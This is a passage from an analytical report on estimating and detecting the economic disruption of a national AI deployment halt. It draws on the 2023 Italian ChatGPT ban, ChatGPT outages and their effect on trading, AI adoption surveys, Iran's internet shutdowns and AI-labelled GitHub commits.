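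The two studies looked at the same ban, but beginners did better in one and worse in the other. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied were too short a period, since software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their weekly figures make this explanation hard to accept. The first week of the ban, 1 to 7 April, included all four of those days and had the largest fall of the whole ban, 7.9% compared with the week before. The falls in the next two weeks were 2.9% and 0.7%, both too small to tell from chance, and the fall in the fourth week was 7.4%.

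The way each team measured output probably matters more. A developer who saves five changes in a day instead of six produces a sixth less on Bonabi's count, but still counts as active on Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure. So more beginners could have been doing something each day while the total amount of work fell. This doesn't settle the matter either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly the same pattern when they count actions.

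The two studies' different definitions of a beginner don't explain their conflicting results either. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted the newer half of accounts as beginners, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter. Both results could hold only if the second-newest quarter had done much better during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change among users of middling experience.

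The effect could go in either direction even within one study. Among people working on the same project, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that experienced Italians became less productive relative to their European peers, while beginners still improved.

On balance, the fall is more believable than the rise, because Bonabi and colleagues had eight weeks of earlier data to check that the countries moved together, while Kreitmeir and Raschky had four days. The rise in beginners' activity also weakened after the correction for testing many outcomes, although the rise in accepted changes did not. But in the weeks before the ban, the gap Bonabi and colleagues measured between Italy and its neighbours differed by as much as 6.6% from its level in the final week, for no particular reason. The 6.4% effect is no bigger than that, and detecting it took data on tens of thousands of users.

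Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper on the question, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), came out while the ban was still in force. It used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional developers and found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Their 2024 paper, which replaced it, used a larger sample and found no such collapse. A verifier who had relied on the first paper might have dismissed a genuine ban as fake because programmers' output fell by only a few per cent instead of by half.

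### How Italians got round the ban

Some Italians kept access to ChatGPT during the ban by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through another country so that the user appears to be there. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, describe users working together to find ways around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the rush to get around the ban by comparing Italy with the level they expected from trends elsewhere in the European Union. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than expected in Italy. The index is scaled to each country's own peak, so this was a very large jump. The excess faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found what they were looking for. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor,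 a network that hides its users' locations, was also about 9% higher than expected that week.

This means that the measured fall in output understates what losing ChatGPT did to those who really lost it. If *a* is the share of developers who had been using ChatGPT, *c* the share of those who got round the ban, and *l* the output that each of the others lost after turning to whatever else was available, then the average fall across all developers is

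*a* × (1 − *c*) × *l*.

Nobody knows *a* or *c* for Italian developers in April 2023. If 40% of them had been using ChatGPT and a quarter of those got round the ban, a 6.4% average fall would mean that each developer who was cut off lost about 21% of their output. If everyone had been using it and nobody got round the ban, each would have lost 6.4%. The same average could therefore come from mild dependence on ChatGPT if few people got round the ban, or from heavy dependence if many did. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which suggests that the ban was harder to get round in offices than at home.

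The jump in VPN searches was also much easier to see than any change in the code. It appeared on the first working day and was visible without matching users or collecting weeks of earlier data. It does not prove that a service is completely unavailable, since people also search for workarounds when a government merely announces a ban. But if a country claimed to have blocked a popular chatbot and nobody there searched for a way around the block, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim.

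The two teams also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say no other general-purpose chatbot was available. Their account is more credible because they give European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. The teams agree that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code, kept working.

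Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. They regard these figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. The gap is within the margin of error, but a smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if Copilot had reduced the loss for some developers.

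### Italian share prices

Investors seemed to take Italy's ChatGPT ban seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu teaches, reports that stocks in highly exposed industries trailed similar European stocks by 8.7%. Firms providing professional, scientific and technological services did worst, and small and new companies trailed large, established ones by around 7%.

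These are large losses for a four-week ban, but they are hard to treat as a measure of disruption. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing an entire month's profit would cut its value by about 0.6%. A fall of 9% makes sense only if investors expected the ban to last much longer than a month or to be followed by other restrictions, or if something else was hurting those firms that April.

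Changes in how people work are better evidence than a fall in share prices, because they can result directly from the AI's absence, while share prices reflect only what investors believe. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to see whether financial analysts in Italy had stopped using the tool during the ban. Their journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, reports that these analysts had cut back and also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Other events affecting an Italian company that month would have affected the foreign analysts' forecasts too, so they can't easily explain the gap.

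### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are a cleaner test of dependence on AI services than bans, although they rarely last long. A ban is announced, and people may react to the announcement as much as to the loss of the service. In an outage, people find out by trying to use the service.

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied trading in American shares while ChatGPT was down. They found eight major outages during market hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours and averaging roughly two hours. The outages came on different days and at different times, so the usual daily trading pattern is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also searched the news to make sure that no other service had failed at the same moment. This check was useful because AI services can fail along with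 many others. In November 2025, for example, a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare took down ChatGPT and other services around the world.

Trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) puts the drop at roughly 10% of the average level, while *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts it at roughly 6%; the researchers' own university published both figures. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news. It became marked only about half an hour after ChatGPT went down, from which the researchers infer that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place trades.

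In comments to Chong, Lin compared ChatGPT outages with power cuts. Earlier research had found that share turnover falls by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a blackout affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers. The comparison may overstate the damage from losing ChatGPT, because an outage affects all of its users and the blackout affected only a small fraction of electricity customers.

An outsider who had only daily totals would probably see nothing unusual. The American stock market is open for six and a half hours, so a 10% fall in trading that lasts two hours removes about 3% of the day's total if trading is spread evenly, and less if investors make up the lost trades later in the afternoon.

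*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) repeated the exercise with more outages, 21 full ones in 2023 and 2024, and concentrated on retail investors, who trade on their own account. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days for the same share, which removes the normal differences between times of day. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. These falls did not occur in a placebo test.

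These averages cover 2,340 companies and about 1.56 million observations, but they are imprecise. The reported statistics imply that the true fall in volume could be anywhere from under 1% to just over 10%. Even this precision required pooling 21 outages. A verifier assessing a single halt would have only one event to study, though it should last longer than an outage.

In some respects the market improved without ChatGPT. During the outages Xiaoxue He studied, volatility was 9% lower, apparently because retail investors were no longer getting similar answers from the same chatbot. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which people offer to buy and sell shares, narrowed slightly. In Italy, however, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the spread widened during the ban. The events differ in many ways, including length: the ban lasted a month and the outages lasted minutes or hours.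 Still, a verifier who planned to watch bid-ask spreads would not know whether to expect them to widen or narrow.

Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools, so an outage of one should not stop the market. A national deployment halt would also remove the alternatives, at least the domestic ones. Trading could then fall more than it did in these outages if investors now rely on AI more than they did in 2023.

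### Four days without a chatbot

Trading volumes and code repositories record what people produced but not how they managed without AI, which matters if workers absorb most of the loss themselves. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Eleven people signed up, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the rules. The other ten were aged 22 to 36, and six were students.

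The participants coped in ways an outsider would struggle to detect. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and others gave tasks up. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, decided her English didn't have to be perfect. An English teacher took much longer to prepare materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two who did ask found people more useful than the chatbot.

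If most workers behaved like this, the first days of a deployment halt would produce longer hours, rougher work and a backlog, and official statistics would take some time to show any of it. But the participants knew they would get their chatbots back in four days. Workers have less reason to postpone tasks when nobody knows if the AI will return, and a backlog that is invisible after four days might be obvious after four weeks.

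The study has no comparison group and does not measure output, so it cannot show how much the participants lost. It also probably left out the most dependent people. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. People who could not do their jobs without AI would have had the same reason to stay away, but they could not opt out of a real halt.

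Users' public complaints can confirm within minutes that an AI service has stopped. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examined Reddit discussions during the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and found frustration, jokes, anxiety and advice on how to cope. Such posts are much weaker evidence of economic loss, since a person who jokes about an outage may have lost very little.

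### The cases compared

A verifier applying these figures to a national deployment halt would have to adjust them both up and down. People in every case could fall back on something, such as an older model or a VPN, and a national halt would remove many of those options. Most of the measurements also date from 2023, when people had been using chatbots for months instead of years. But these cut-offs came with little or no warning, while a government planning a halt could give firms time to prepare.

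| Case | Length | Who lost access | What outsiders could see | Effect size | Available substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Almost three weeks | All customers worldwide | Failed requests | Anthropic gave no figure | Opus 4.8, competitors' models |
| ChatGPT ban in Italy, 2023: programming | Four weeks | Users in Italy, apart from those who got round the ban | GitHub activity, VPN searches | Kreitmeir and Raschky: no significant overall change, beginners about 10% more likely to be active for two days. Bonabi and colleagues: output down 6.4%, beginners down 15.2% | GitHub Copilot, VPNs |
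| ChatGPT ban in Italy, 2023: share prices | Four weeks | Same users | Share prices, analysts' forecasts | Bertomeu and colleagues: exposed firms about 9% behind less exposed ones | Same substitutes |
| Eight ChatGPT outages, 2023 | 18 minutes to four hours | ChatGPT users | Trading volume, after about half an hour | Down roughly 6% (Lee) or 10% (Chong) | Other AI tools, for investors who had them |
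| 21 ChatGPT outages, 2023–2024 | Part of a trading day | ChatGPT users | Retail trading volume | He: down 5.6% | Other AI tools |
| Diary study in South Korea | Four working days | Ten volunteers | Almost nothing | Oh and colleagues did not measure output | Search engines, colleagues, longer hours |

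## Estimating how much disruption a real halt should cause

A verifier needs to estimate how much disruption a real deployment halt would cause before it can interpret a rival's economic data. Suppose the rival's economy is running normally two weeks after it announced a halt. If the verifier expected a real halt to cut output by 10%, this suggests that the AI is still running, but if it expected a cut of 0.1%, the economy would look normal even if the halt were real. Similarly, a 1% fall in output fits a real halt if the verifier expected 1%, but if it expected 0.1%, something else probably caused most of the fall.

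The verifier should write down its forecast before looking at the data, including a range and a date by which the effects should appear. Otherwise officials can interpret the same lack of disruption as good preparation if they trust the rival, or as proof of fraud if they distrust it.

### Multiplying three numbers

In the earlier formula for economic loss, *a* × *l* × (1 − *s*), *a* was the share of firms that use AI, which works only if firms are of similar size. For a forecast, *a* should be the share of output that AI users produce. As before, *l* is the share of that output that would be lost if users had no alternative, and *s* is the fraction of the loss that substitution offsets.

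The usual starting point for *a* in the United States is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late July 2026, 21.8% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the survey. Suppose these firms produce 22% of output and, using two invented figures, would lose 10% of it without AI and could replace half the loss. The economy would then lose 22% × 10% × 50%, or about 1.1%, of its output. By 1 November the share of firms had risen to 25.0%, which raises the forecast to 1.25%.

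Suppose that AI users produce 90% of the software industry's output, and that in a halt they would lose 30% of that output and could replace none of the loss. The industry would then lose 27%. All three inputs are invented, and the 90% is well above the official figure for the nearest sector. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 39.7% for the information sector in May 2026, though that sector also includes publishing, broadcasting and telecoms.

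The two forecasts may not be compatible. If software made up 5% of the economy and lost 27% of its output, that alone would reduce national output by 1.35%, more than the forecast loss for all industries together. A verifier who forecast each sector separately and added up the results would notice this, and would also see that a small national loss can include a severe one in a single industry.

### How many firms use AI, and how much they produce

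Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then began asking about AI used in any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). With the other inputs unchanged, the disruption forecast for a halt would have risen from 0.5% to 0.9%, although firms were using AI much as before. The old question was probably closer to what a verifier needs, since a firm that uses AI to make its product has more to lose than one that uses it for emails.

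The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found the new term in the questionnaire, next to a reminder of the old one. In the next results, the share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. A verifier should not read much into the small drop in yes answers so soon after the wording changed.

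Counting firms also understates how much of the economy uses AI, because large firms use it more. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the months to early October, against 23.3% of firms with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. If the same ratio still held in November 2026, the 25% of firms that used AI would account for about 44% of employment. Using 44% for *a* raises the forecast from 1.25% to 2.2%. These firms' share of output could be higher still, since *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found more AI use at more productive firms.

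Other surveys give very different totals. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with 250 or more, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Only 15% of those businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

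Researchers find that last gap wherever they ask about depth. The Census working paper found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption among workers as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. A verifier who puts 69% or 86% into the formula should therefore pair it with a smaller *l*, because a broad definition of use includes many firms that a halt would barely affect.

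### What users would lose

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a representative sample of American workers who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. This quarterly question is close to asking how much time they would lose in a halt. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, and it had saved 2.2% of all work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In a 40-hour week, that is about 53 minutes for the average worker, or two and a quarter hours for each user.

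If AI disappeared and nobody worked longer, output would fall by roughly 2.2%. This figure estimates the product of *a* and *l*, so the verifier doesn't need to know either one separately. The invented 10% loss therefore seems too high, because if AI-using firms account for 44% of the economy, a total loss of 2.2% means that they would lose about 5%. If substitution then made up for half of the total loss, the forecast would again be 1.1%.

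The estimate could be too low for two reasons. The highest answer Bick and colleagues offer is more than four extra hours, which groups someone who would need five with someone who could not do the job at all. They also survey only workers, so they miss the time saved when a company's software answers customers' calls without any employee involved. The estimate could also be too high, because workers may overestimate how much AI helps them and may not have produced much in the hours they saved.

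Data on pay and hours show much less. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, such as accounting, customer support and programming. They linked the answers to government records and used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot adopters with similar non-adopters. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, adoption had made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects above 1% with data to June 2024.

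These results are out of date because they predate the spread of AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Even for 2024, they do not show that switching off chatbots would have been harmless. In the Danish surveys, users estimated that they saved 2.8% of their work hours, and 85% of them spent at least some of that time on other tasks. In a halt, those tasks would be done late or not at all, while pay and contracted hours stayed the same. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in the earlier version that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay. The forecast effect of a halt on payroll data should therefore be close to zero, even when the forecast effect on output is not.

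Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. If they are right, *l* is close to zero at most firms, and most of the disruption from a halt would come from the remaining tenth of firms.

### From code to finished products

The size of the loss also depends on which stage of production the verifier looks at. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. It compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but raised the number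 of releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%.

The table shows what would happen at each stage if a halt exactly undid these gains. Output that has grown to 2.8 times its old level has to fall by 64% to return to that level.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations of tools (before = 1) | Fall if a halt undid the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
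| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

A halt could therefore sharply reduce the new code added to repositories while slowing the release of finished software much less. App users might notice nothing. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen but total use of newly launched apps had not. People could also keep using the apps they already have during a halt.

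The invented 30% loss for software falls between the figures for projects and releases. If programmers like these produced 90% of the industry's output and had no alternative, a halt would cut commits by about 58% and releases by about 21%. A verifier who forecast a 27% loss for the industry and then counted commits would find a real halt suspiciously severe.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people further along. Someone still has to review each change and decide what to ship, and extra code does not give them extra hours. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, if human effort stays fixed and the amount of code reaching a stage changes by a factor *A*, the stage's output changes by a factor of

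[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*).

*θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on incoming code, and *ρ* is −3 when the elasticity is 0.25. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the code raises the stage's output by only 21%, and a halt that returned programmers to their old pace would remove just that gain. But if the firm had let programmers go, and those who remained wrote half as much code after the halt as the team did before it had AI, the stage's output would be 39% below its level before AI. It is therefore reasonable to forecast that a halt would only reverse past gains in a country that adopted AI recently, but that forecast of the disruption is too low for a country whose firms can no longer work as they used to.

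The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use. This software may run payrolls, warehouses and hospitals, so a halt could harm them more than we would expect from app store data.

An estimate from slightly earlier data is much smaller. Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to contributions by 160,097 GitHub programmers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American programmers' new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). They estimated that this level of use had raised commits by 3.6%, based on comparing the same programmers at different times. A verifier who assumed that losing AI meant losing the 29% of code it wrote would have forecast a fall eight times too large, because programmers would have written most of that code anyway.

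Newer tools explain only part of the gap between 3.6% and 180%, because Demirer and colleagues estimate an effect of about 40% from code completion alone, the oldest of their three generations of tools. Daniotti et al. say that errors in detecting AI code lower their estimate. Demirer and colleagues' estimate would be too high if people adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, although matching on earlier activity should limit this. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, a forecast of how far commits would fall in a halt should range from a few per cent to more than half.

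### How substitution changes the forecast

The input *s* varies most from one halt to another and is the hardest to measure. The table changes only *s* and keeps the other inputs from the two worked cases, with adoption at 25% for the economy and 90% for software. The values of *s* are guesses.

| Kind of halt | *s* | Loss in the whole economy | Loss in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider stops and its competitors continue | 0.95 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
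| All providers stop after six months' notice | 0.8 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| All providers stop without notice, but firms can run open models | 0.5 | 1.25% | 13.5% |
| All AI stops without notice, including models on private machines | 0.1 | 2.25% | 24.3% |

When one provider stops, some firms have fewer alternatives than Claude Fable 5's customers did. Humlum and Vestergaard found, in an earlier version of their paper, that 38% of Danish firms in the exposed occupations had their own chatbot. These chatbots were often a thin layer of software on top of OpenAI's service, so they would stop working if that service stopped.

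Open models reduce the disruption a halt should cause, because firms that have already downloaded them can keep using them. The forecast should therefore cover only the services the halt order can reach, and allow for users who get round it, as many Italians did in 2023.

Most firms still have the people who did the work before AI. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their staff numbers over the previous six months, and 2.0% reported a decrease, according to Tabarrok. In the Census working paper, two-thirds of AI-using firms use it only to help workers with tasks. But firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs, so the firms that depend most on AI are the most likely to lack staff who can take the work back.

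Advance notice raises *s* from the first day. Outsiders can easily miss notice that ministries give privately, and a verifier who then assumes a sudden halt will forecast too much disruption.

Changes in skills can also reduce *s*, but more slowly, over several years. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) studied 5,346 programmers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the month they adopted it, these programmers worked in 2.5 more programming languages, up from an average of 0.9. Quispe and Xu stress that the programmers had not necessarily learned the new languages. A Python specialist may now be responsible for a Rust program that they cannot fix without AI. That program would not have existed before AI, so there is no old way of working to go back to. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may adopt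 the agent after deciding to start a project in an unfamiliar language. About two-thirds of the increase also remained when Quispe and Xu excluded work co-signed by Claude, so some of these programmers may be able to manage without it.

A halt would remove some of the work that AI created. In the later Danish paper, about 17% of chatbot users at firms that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, including checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. Workers could stop doing those tasks during a halt and spend the time on the backlog.

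### Dependence in the United States and China

A verifier has much more data for judging an American halt than a Chinese one. The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and Bick and colleagues update their estimate of hours saved every quarter. But these sources provide little evidence about *s*. The most direct American evidence on *s* is an opinion poll by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78% of small firms using AI said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. Firms that oppose regulation have reason to say it would harm them, and the answers don't show how large the losses would be.

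Neither the OECD's figures nor the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues covers China. Daniotti et al. compared China and the United States directly, but only for programmers. At the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India, while China and Russia lagged behind. Daniotti et al. suggest that Chinese programmers used AI less because American providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and because censorship limits local use, although many people connect through VPNs.

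That comparison is a weak basis for forecasting how much disruption a Chinese halt would cause today. It covers one programming language on one website, and many Chinese programmers use a domestic alternative, Gitee. The Chinese sample was about 12,000 programmers, compared with 100,097 in the American one. The data also stop just before the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so they miss whatever Chinese firms have built on domestic models since.

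Blocked access also affects substitution. Chinese users already do without most American services, so if China halted, they would lose their main providers and have few foreign ones to turn to. But Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, which would raise *s*. It is hard to say whether *s* would be higher or lower than in the United States.

A verifier that misjudges how much China depends on AI could err in either direction. If it relied on the 2024 figures and China had since caught up with the United States, it would expect little disruption and might accept a fake halt because the economy showed little. If it wrongly assumed that China depended on AI as much as the United States, it might reject a real halt because the economy showed little disruption. A wide forecast is safer, but it makes a lack of disruption less informative. If the expected loss runs from 0.2%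 to 4%, a loss too small to measure is evidence against only the upper part of that range.

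## Choosing which signs of disruption to watch

A verifier with a forecast of the disruption still has to choose which signs to watch. A halt that cuts national output by 1% might double the wait on a bank's phone line, raise the price of translation by a third and leave most factories as busy as before. The best signs respond within days, vary little in ordinary times and come from records the halting party can't easily alter. The last criterion counts against some of the most obvious candidates.

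### Testing the service from outside

The quickest test is to send the service a request, as Claude Fable 5's customers could. One successful response disproves a claim that the service is off everywhere. A failed request proves less, because the halting party may have blocked only foreigners.

Iran's internet shutdowns in 2026 show how large that difference can be. The government cut the country off from the global internet from 8 to 25 January and again from 1 March to 26 May. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) measured both shutdowns from abroad, using daily internet scans by the company Censys, which records the computers that respond. Censys could see about 935,000 computers in Iran before the first shutdown. That number fell by 98% in January and by about 99% in the spring. The count for Turkey, which had no shutdown,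 stayed steady, so a fault in the scanning can't explain the fall.

Outsiders could therefore confirm the cut-off without the Iranian government's help, but only at the border. Iran also has a National Information Network, which keeps government and critical services running inside the country when the international connection is off, and the researchers could not observe it. A government could treat AI the same way, refusing foreign requests while answering domestic ones, so that tests from abroad would suggest a halt while the AI was still running. A verifier also needs people inside the country to send requests, such as embassy staff or employees at a foreign firm's local office.

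Some outside evidence would have misled anyone who relied on it alone. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of these announcements during a shutdown, and the share of its address blocks that other networks could see fell from 85.1% to 54.7%. In 2026 Iran kept announcing 80% to 88% of its address blocks while its gateway silently discarded the traffic sent to them. Someone who had learned from 2019 to watch the announcements would have missed both 2026 shutdowns.

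The Censys scans, by contrast, overcounted. After access returned, they showed about 3.6 times as many computers in Iran as before the shutdowns. Most of the extra computers, roughly 3 million, did not exist. Equipment at Iran's gateway was answering the scans on behalf of unused addresses. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka discovered this by probing the addresses themselves, and recommend comparing several kinds of measurement because no single one is reliable.

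Public monitors of internet shutdowns already combine measurements. Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) uses routing announcements, its own probes and the stray traffic that infected or misconfigured computers send, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). NetBlocks and Cloudflare Radar also publish outside measurements of national cut-offs. These monitors detect complete cut-offs better than partial ones. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) says that IODA and Cloudflare cannot easily detect throttling in only part of the country. A throttled AI service would be similarly hard to detect, since it would still answer a tester's occasional request.

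### Complaints from users

Complaints about an AI service can begin before the provider's recorded start of a failure. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time. According to Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, complaints about ChatGPT began at 10:42 Eastern time, 16 minutes before the start time on OpenAI's status page. The tracking site Downdetector eventually received more than 340,000 reports, its highest total for ChatGPT in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

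Complaint counts can also show where a service has failed. At about the same time that day, Downdetector had over 35,000 ChatGPT reports from the United States and over 2,800 from India, according to Republic World's *Global AI Blackout*. If only one country halted AI, complaints should surge there and stay normal elsewhere.

But ordinary outages produce the same surge, and they are common. Outage.Report counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in 12 months, averaging about an hour each. Another tracker, IsDown, logged 192 in under a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok*. The trackers evidently count different things as incidents. Complaints about Gemini also rose on 3 September, although Google never confirmed a full outage. Some of those users may have blamed the wrong service, or Gemini may have had problems handling extra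 traffic from users of the other services.

A halt would last much longer than an outage, but people would probably not keep complaining for much longer. They report a fault because they hope someone will fix it, and they have little reason to keep reporting a service that their government has switched off. Complaint counts are therefore useful for dating the start of a halt, but they are a poor way to check whether it is still in force a month later. They can also be faked, since anyone can file a complaint, including the halting party.

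### Waiting times in customer support

Customer support wait times are a more direct measure of lost service, and a verifier can collect them by phoning banks, airlines and insurers. The calls need to start before the halt, because a 20-minute wait is evidence of disruption only if waits are normally shorter.

Waiting times can magnify a modest loss. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, callers ring one operator at random times. If the operator is busy for a share *b* of the day, the average wait is

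*b* / (1 − *b*) × the average length of a call.

Suppose a call centre has one operator, who is busy 80% of the time, and calls last five minutes on average. The average wait is 20 minutes. If an AI halt sends the operator 19% more calls, the operator is busy 95% of the time and the average wait rises to 95 minutes. Real call centres have many operators and shorter waits, but their queues also lengthen steeply as they approach full capacity. If software had been answering most of the calls before the halt, the queue would grow until callers gave up.

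Storms, strikes and public holidays also lengthen phone queues, so the verifier should ring many firms in several industries. The halting party could lengthen queues by sending operators home, but it would have to keep them home at all of these firms.

### Public code and its AI labels

Many AI coding agents sign their work, usually with a line in the commit that names the agent as a co-author. The research organisation METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4% in February. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* reports that this share rose from 0.7% in the last week of September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026. By the end of October, 21% of a sample of 1,805 public pull requests (requests to merge changes into a project) carried an agent's signature, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026).

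If a country really switched off its coding agents, the labels those agents leave on programmers' work should mostly disappear within hours. Few other signs would change so much so quickly. But *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers can disable all of these labels through configuration files. For Claude Code, this takes only one setting.

A drop in total commits is harder to fake than a drop in AI-labeled commits. Suppose a country's programmers make a million public commits a week, and 200,000 of them carry an AI label. In a real halt, the labels disappear and programmers write perhaps half of that code by hand, so the total falls to 900,000. In a fake halt, the government tells everyone to turn the labels off, and the total stays at a million. To imitate a real halt, the government would also have to persuade programmers to make 100,000 fewer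 commits a week and lose that work, or to move that many commits into private repositories, which would require thousands of people to cooperate and keep quiet.

The total is also hard to interpret because it has grown quickly and published counts differ. By Conffab's count, public commits on GitHub rose from 27.7 million to 57.8 million a week between late September and mid-March, or about 3% a week. If that growth continued, a 6% fall, about what Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy, would only return the total to its level two weeks earlier. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes a much higher figure of 275 million a week from GitHub's chief operating officer, which may include private projects. The verifier should use the same count throughout.

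Labelled commits also rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with a halt:

- Pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent fell from about 45,000 a week in December 2025 to about 12,000 in late October 2026, according to Amplifying. This was a real decline of nearly three-quarters, and nobody had halted anything.
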